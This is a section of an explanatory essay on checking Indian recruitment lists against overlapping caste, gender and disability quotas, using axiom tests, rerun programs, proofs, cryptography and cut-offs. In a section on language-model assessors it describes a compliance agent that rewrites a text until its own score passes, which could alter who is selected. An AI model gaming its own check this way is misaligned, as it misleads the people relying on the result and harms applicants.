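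Before it invites applications, the laboratory should settle everything that depends only on marks, classes and traits, including how to count a woman athlete. It should refer questions about what the law now requires, or about facts that no existing category fits, to whoever has the power to answer them, and record who answered, when and under what authority. When a parliamentary committee looked into the 2004 letter, it found that the letter had not come from the department's secretariat, but it could not trace the origin.

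## Checking an allocation against overlapping quotas

Checking a list of winners requires more than counting. A list can have enough women in the open posts, enough Scheduled Caste candidates in the Scheduled Caste posts, and so on, and still give a job to the wrong person.

### Two lists with the same counts

Suppose a recruiter has three open posts and two Scheduled Caste posts, and must give at least one post in each category to a woman. Eight people apply.

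| Applicant | Marks | Unlawful list | Lawful list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjun, general-category man | 95 | open post | open post |
| Balram, Scheduled Caste man | 92 | open post | open post |
| Chirag, general-category man | 90 | nothing | nothing |
| Deepak, general-category man | 88 | nothing | nothing |
| Ekta, Scheduled Caste woman | 85 | Scheduled Caste post | open post |
| Falgun, Scheduled Caste man | 83 | Scheduled Caste post | Scheduled Caste post |
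| Gita, general-category woman | 80 | open post | nothing |
| Harini, Scheduled Caste woman | 78 | nothing | Scheduled Caste post |

Both lists fill all five posts and have one woman in each category. The unlawful list, which the 1995 procedure would have produced, also leaves no justified envy. Chirag and Deepak outrank Gita, but she has her post because of the women's minimum. Harini has the lowest marks, so nobody with lower marks has a post ahead of her.

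The mistake is that Ekta holds a Scheduled Caste post instead of an open one. She has higher marks than Gita and would also count toward the women's minimum in the open category, so she should get the open post. That would free a Scheduled Caste post for Harini. Ekta has no reason to sue because she has a job either way. Harini does, but she cannot name a selected candidate with lower marks than hers.

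For these applicants, 74 lists fill every post and meet both women's minimums. Only four of them leave no justified envy, and only one of those satisfies all four axioms. The next table applies the axioms to both lists, using the applicants' initials and n for the number of guaranteed posts a list fills.

| Axiom | Unlawful list: open {A, B, G}, Scheduled Castes {E, F} | Lawful list: open {A, B, E}, Scheduled Castes {F, H} |
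|---|---|---|
| Non-wastefulness | Pass: no post is empty | Pass: no post is empty |
| Maximal accommodation of horizontal reservations | Pass: n is 1 in each category, and adding C, D or H would not raise it | Pass: n is 1 in each category, and adding C, D or G would not raise it |
| No justified envy | Pass: C and D outrank G, but putting either in her place would reduce n to 0 | Pass: C and D outrank E, but putting either in her place would reduce n to 0; G outranks H but is not eligible for her post |
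| Compliance with vertical reservations | **Fail:** E outranks G, and putting her in G's place would leave n at 1 | Pass: F and H rank below everyone on the open list, and neither would raise n there |

Falgun also outranks Gita, but he has no claim to her post, because replacing her with a man would leave the women's minimum unfilled.

To run these tests, a checker needs the marks, class, traits and result of every applicant, including those who weren't selected, but doesn't need the recruiter's program. A failed test also identifies the people involved, here Ekta and Gita, so a court can examine their specific cases.

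### Running the selection again

A checker can also write her own program to apply the choice rule and compare its list with the recruiter's. Sönmez and Yenmez proved that, under one-to-one counting, only one choice rule satisfies all four axioms. Given the same applicants and tie-breaking method, a list that differs from that rule's in who is selected, or for which vertical category, must therefore violate at least one axiom.

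*Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker of this kind for financial exchanges that collect offers to buy and sell and then match them. Regulators require the matching to be fair, meaning that a less competitive offer cannot trade while a more competitive one remains partly unfilled. The researchers proved that any two fair matchings with the same total volume give each trader the same quantity, so a checker can compare quantities trader by trader and ignore who traded with whom. They ran their program on real data from an exchange.

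A quota checker should similarly ignore which horizontal minimum each winner fills, because correct programs can differ on that.

*The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) describes a similar checker and explains what its results mean. If the outputs differ, the exchange has violated at least one required property, but the comparison does not show which. If they match, the exchange's output is correct for that set of orders, though its program could still fail on another.

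The second programmer also has to interpret the law independently. If both programmers work from the same faulty instruction, such as step 4.1 of the 2019 constables' recruitment, their programs will produce the same unlawful list.

### Certificates that anyone can check

When applicants have several traits, a recruiter can publish a short proof that the list fills as many guaranteed posts as possible. Suppose the open list guarantees one post to a woman and two to disabled people. The only disabled applicant is a woman, Nisha, and 20 other women apply. The recruiter states that Nisha fills one disability post and another woman fills the women's post. Anyone who knows the applicants' traits can confirm that this fills two guaranteed posts.

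The recruiter proves that no list could fill three guaranteed posts by naming Nisha and the women's post. Every pairing of an applicant with a guaranteed post includes either Nisha or the women's post, because only Nisha can fill a disability post. A list can use each person and each post only once, so it can fill at most two guaranteed posts. The mathematician Dénes König proved in 1931 that a proof of this kind exists for every such problem.

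However, this certificate does not take marks into account. The unlawful list in the eight-applicant example still has a valid certificate, because Gita fills one women's minimum and Ekta fills the other.

### Proving that the program is correct

The checks so far cover one list at a time, but a mathematical proof can cover every list a program could produce. Researchers write the rule and its axioms in the language of a proof assistant, software that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Garg and colleagues used one called Coq, and their proof has about 450 lemmas and theorems in 9,000 lines. Coq can extract a working program from the proof, so a regulator can run the algorithm the researchers proved correct.

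Writing proofs that a computer can check used to require specialists, but language models can now do much of the work. Nikhil Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates an economics paper into the proof language Lean, which then checks the proofs. One paper uses about a week's usage allowance on a $200-a-month plan. The library has 20 complete papers, including Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on deferred acceptance. It doesn't include Sönmez and Yenmez's paper, but someone could translate that in the same way.

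Lean cannot check whether the model translated a statement correctly, and Nikhil Garg writes that errors are most common in this translation. With quotas, a definition could itself contain the legal mistake. For example, if a programmer defined reserved-class women as ineligible for open women's posts, Lean could accept a proof that the 1995 procedure leaves no justified envy. Someone who knows the law therefore has to read the definitions, but can leave the proof to Lean.

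The program that runs may also differ from the one in the proof. In *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026), Lean checks a matching procedure that generates its own certificates. The definitions in the proof cannot run as a program, so the researchers wrote separate Python versions. Lean would not detect a mistake in the Python code.

### Keeping the files private

An outsider checking a selection list against the quotas needs other applicants' marks, reservation categories and disabilities. The disability quota covers mental illness, among other conditions, and many applicants with a mental illness would not want a recruiter to publish that fact.

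Cryptography offers a way to check the list without publishing the files:

1. Before selecting anyone, the recruiter publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from all the files. It cannot later substitute different files without changing the code.
2. Each applicant receives a receipt that lets her confirm that the committed files contain her correct marks, class and traits.
3. The recruiter publishes the winners with a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that the stated rule selects these people from the committed files, but reveals nothing else about them.

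Grigoryan and Möller (2023) note in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* that research on such protocols has mainly concerned auctions. The method would suit recruitment, but it has the same limits as other proofs. An applicant can check her own entry but cannot tell whether a rival's caste certificate is false. A valid proof could also show that the recruiter followed the 1995 procedure without showing that the procedure itself was sound.

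### What the checks cost

How much work each check takes depends on how the recruiter counts people with several traits. The table assumes three traits and five categories of post.

| Check | One-to-one counting | One-to-all counting |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom tests | At most 320 comparisons of marks, each with a small trait-matching | The same comparisons with simple addition, but a search if a minimum is unfilled |
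| Second program | One run, which stays quick for long lists | A search through combinations of traits, and an agreed way to choose between lawful lists |
| Certificate | One line for each guaranteed post filled, and a proof of the same length that no list fills more | A simple count if every minimum is met; otherwise no short proof is known that works in every case |
| Machine-checked proof | Once for each rule | Once for each rule, after someone has chosen it |
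| Cryptographic proof | Grows with the number of steps in the selection | The same, and much larger if it has to cover a search |

The number of comparisons stays small even with 100,000 applicants because people with the same traits fill the same guarantees. For each combination of traits, the checker needs only the lowest scorer on a list and the highest eligible scorer not on it. Three traits give eight combinations, so each list takes at most 64 (8 × 8) comparisons.

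Under one-to-all counting, the search is needed when the minimums add up to more than the number of posts. Suppose there are two posts, with minimums of one woman, one disabled person and one former soldier, and three people apply, each with one of these traits. Any two of them leave a minimum unfilled. Every list would therefore violate the axiom on horizontal reservations, because the person left out could always fill the remaining minimum. The checker has to determine instead whether any possible list meets more of the minimums, which can take much longer when there are many traits.

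With one-to-all counting, two programs' results may also differ only because each program found a different lawful list. The recruiter can avoid this by announcing how it will choose among lawful lists. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) describes two methods of choosing among valid allocations in a similar problem. One minimises the sum of the winners' ranks, and the other makes the worst winner's rank as good as possible.

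### What applicants can find out for themselves

Most applicants will never run a program. Grigoryan and Möller measure how many of them would have to pool their information to discover an error if the authority told each person only her own result. A group detects an error if its members' results could not have come from the promised rule, whatever everyone else's marks and preferences were. For a rule φ and a set of applicants θ, the auditability index is

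#φ(θ) = max over wrong results ω of min { |I| : group I detects ω }.

The index for a set of applicants is the number of people needed to detect the error that is hardest to find. The worst-case index is the highest such number across all possible sets of applicants.

*Auditability in School Choice*, by Grigoryan and Möller, proves that two people's information is always enough to detect an error when applicants choose in a fixed, known order. Under deferred acceptance, it may take every applicant's information. Suppose two applicants should each get their first choice, but the authority swaps their places and gives each her second. If even one other person's preferences are unknown, the swap could be correct, because that person might have applied to one of the two colleges and started a chain of rejections that led to it. Deferred acceptance would end the disputes over migration in the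 civil services, but its drawback is that candidates could not check the result by comparing notes.

The theory also covers quotas for a single group when all posts are identical. If R of Q posts are reserved, the worst-case index is R + 2 under the minimum-guarantee rule and at least the larger of Q − R + 1 and R + 2 under the over-and-above rule. With 100 posts and 20 reserved, that means 22 people under the first rule and at least 81 under the second. Under the over-and-above rule, a rejected member of the group may have to prove that higher-scoring members should have held open posts, which requires their marks, as in Harini's complaint about Ekta.

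#### Published cut-offs

Indian applicants usually have more information with which to check an allocation. Hu and Zhang (2025) write in *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions* that Indian universities and government recruiters publish the cut-offs for each category and the names of those selected, and that families and advocacy groups routinely use the cut-offs to check whether reservations were applied correctly.

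In the eight-applicant example, separate cut-offs for women would expose the fault. On the unlawful list, the lowest-scoring woman has 80 marks in the open posts and 85 in the Scheduled Caste posts. Ekta can see that her 85 marks should have won her an open post. Harini's 78 is below both cut-offs, so comparing her own marks with them gives her no reason to complain. She would have to notice that the cut-off for Scheduled Caste women is higher than the one for open posts. If nobody used a barred concession, this means that the recruiter kept a Scheduled Caste woman off the open list.

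Even that signal would disappear if there were another Scheduled Caste post. The 1995 procedure would give the post to Harini, and the cut-off for Scheduled Caste women would fall to 78, below the cut-off of 80 for women in open posts. Ekta would still be in the wrong post, but only she or someone with the full list of marks could tell.

A single cut-off for each category would be less useful. On the lawful list, the lowest mark in an open post is Ekta's 85, but Chirag scored 90 and did not get a job. He could reasonably suspect a mistake unless the recruiter published separate cut-offs for women and for applicants selected without the women's minimum.

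Hu and Zhang study when an applicant can work out both her college and her type of seat from her own score and the cut-offs. They allow two methods. Under the open-first method, she has an open seat if she meets the open cut-off and a reserved seat otherwise. Under the reserve-first method, she has a reserved seat if she meets her group's cut-off and an open seat otherwise. Suppose three members of a reserved group are admitted with scores of 10, 7 and 4. The person with 7 gets the reserved seat and the other two get open seats. Neither method would produce this result.

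The theory does not yet cover horizontal reservations, but it is relevant to the dispute over unfilled seats for Other Backward Classes. The forward transfer can leave a Scheduled Caste student in a reserved seat while someone with lower marks holds a converted Other Backward Classes seat. If applicants treat converted seats as open, the open-first method fails. The backward transfer avoids this problem and so makes it easier for students to check their type of seat, but it can admit people with lower marks.

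Hu and Zhang assume that the published cut-offs are true. Hakimov and Raghavan (2025), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish between checking that an authority calculated a result correctly and checking that it used the promised procedure at all. Cut-offs are enough to check the calculation, but to check the procedure, applicants must also apply to one school at a time and learn from each answer. Hakimov's summary of the work says that this combination prevents a corrupt designer from switching procedures or giving false information without the students noticing. A laboratory experiment strongly supported both solutions.

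Recruiters could also publish an anonymous table with each applicant's marks, class, traits and result. Anyone could then run all four axiom tests. In a small recruitment, however, colleagues might recognise the only disabled candidate.

### Whether hiding a caste would have paid

No published list can show whether someone lost a post by declaring her caste, because that depends on what the recruiter would have done if she had not declared it. In the eight-applicant example, Harini is the only rejected applicant with a class to hide. Hiding it would not have helped her under the 1995 procedure, because Gita would still have outranked her for the open women's post. A checker who reran the procedure with Harini's class hidden would therefore find no problem, even though the same procedure penalised Kavita for declaring her class in the earlier five-applicant example.

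An unsound procedure can still produce a lawful list. If Ekta had not applied, the 1995 procedure and its replacement would both have given open posts to Arjun, Balram and Gita, and Scheduled Caste posts to Falgun and Harini.

To test whether an applicant could gain by hiding a class or trait, a checker has to rerun the recruiter's program with altered applications. A rejected applicant with a class and two traits could hide one or more of them in seven ways, so checking her case alone takes seven runs. The results hold only for that set of applicants. A proof is better here. Sönmez and Yenmez showed that their two-step rule never penalises anyone for declaring a class or trait, so if a recruiter can prove that its program follows the rule, nobody has to test individual cases.

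### Language models as assessors

A language model could read the job notice, the judgments and the list of selected candidates together, which the other methods cannot do, but there is little evidence that it would judge the list correctly. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) built an agent that scores texts from 0 to 1 for compliance with 13 legal instruments, including Canadian and Quebec laws, treaties and city documents. In their test, it separated every compliant text from every non-compliant one, and its scores stayed stable when they repeated the queries. But the test used only 15 texts, all labelled by one person, and none was a list of people selected under quotas.

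The agent's design would also work poorly for quotas. It scores a text using one summary of the law, which the model writes from the three passages closest to the query "what are the key points of this document?", instead of looking up the relevant provisions. Such a summary of *Saurav Yadav* could easily leave out the sentence about shifting a woman to an open post. That sentence is the main support for the axiom that the unlawful list violates.

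If a text scores 0.80 or less, the agent rewrites it up to three times to raise the score, then passes it to a person if it still fails. This might improve a privacy policy, but if the text is a list of people selected for jobs, the agent could change who gets a job until the list scores above 0.80. The same model does both the rewriting and the scoring.

The agent used an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, so today's leading models may do considerably better. The eight-applicant example would be a simple test. Of the 74 lists that meet the counts, 73 are unlawful, and researchers know in advance which axiom each one breaks. A model that checks only the counts would approve all 74. A useful assessor would reject the list with Gita in an open post and explain that the post should go to Ekta.

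Until such tests exist, it makes more sense to have the model extract the rules and any barred concessions from the documents, have a person confirm them, and run the axiom tests with an ordinary program.

### False records and wrong readings of the law

All of these methods assume the applicants' records are correct. If Falgun's caste certificate is false, one of the two Scheduled Caste posts should be empty, because every other member of the class already has a post. But the list would still pass all four axiom tests, and a second program working from the same records would reproduce it.

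The Chicago school board's inspector general audited more than 18,200 elementary school admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. Grigoryan and Möller quote the inspector general as saying that many principals did not know all the rules, which were scattered across several places, and that others knew the rules and broke them. One principal improperly admitted her four children, a niece and a nephew. Documentation errors may have caused some of the failures. Testing the assignment algorithm alone would not have uncovered these problems.

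Errors can also keep people out of the applicant pool. In 2020, Boston's school system wrongly prevented some students from applying to its selective exam schools. A student's tutor, not the system's internal audit, discovered the mistake. The Rajasthan High Court's separate shortlists similarly kept qualified candidates out of the final marks.

The axioms depend on a reading of the law, and that reading can change. In the first section's dispute between Charu and Esha over a disability quota, a checker using Sönmez and Yenmez's axioms would reject the list that includes Esha, while a checker following the policy that the Supreme Court endorsed in April 2026 would reject the list that includes Charu. Both checkers could be free of errors, so anyone who certifies a list should state which reading of the law the check used and the date on which that reading applied.
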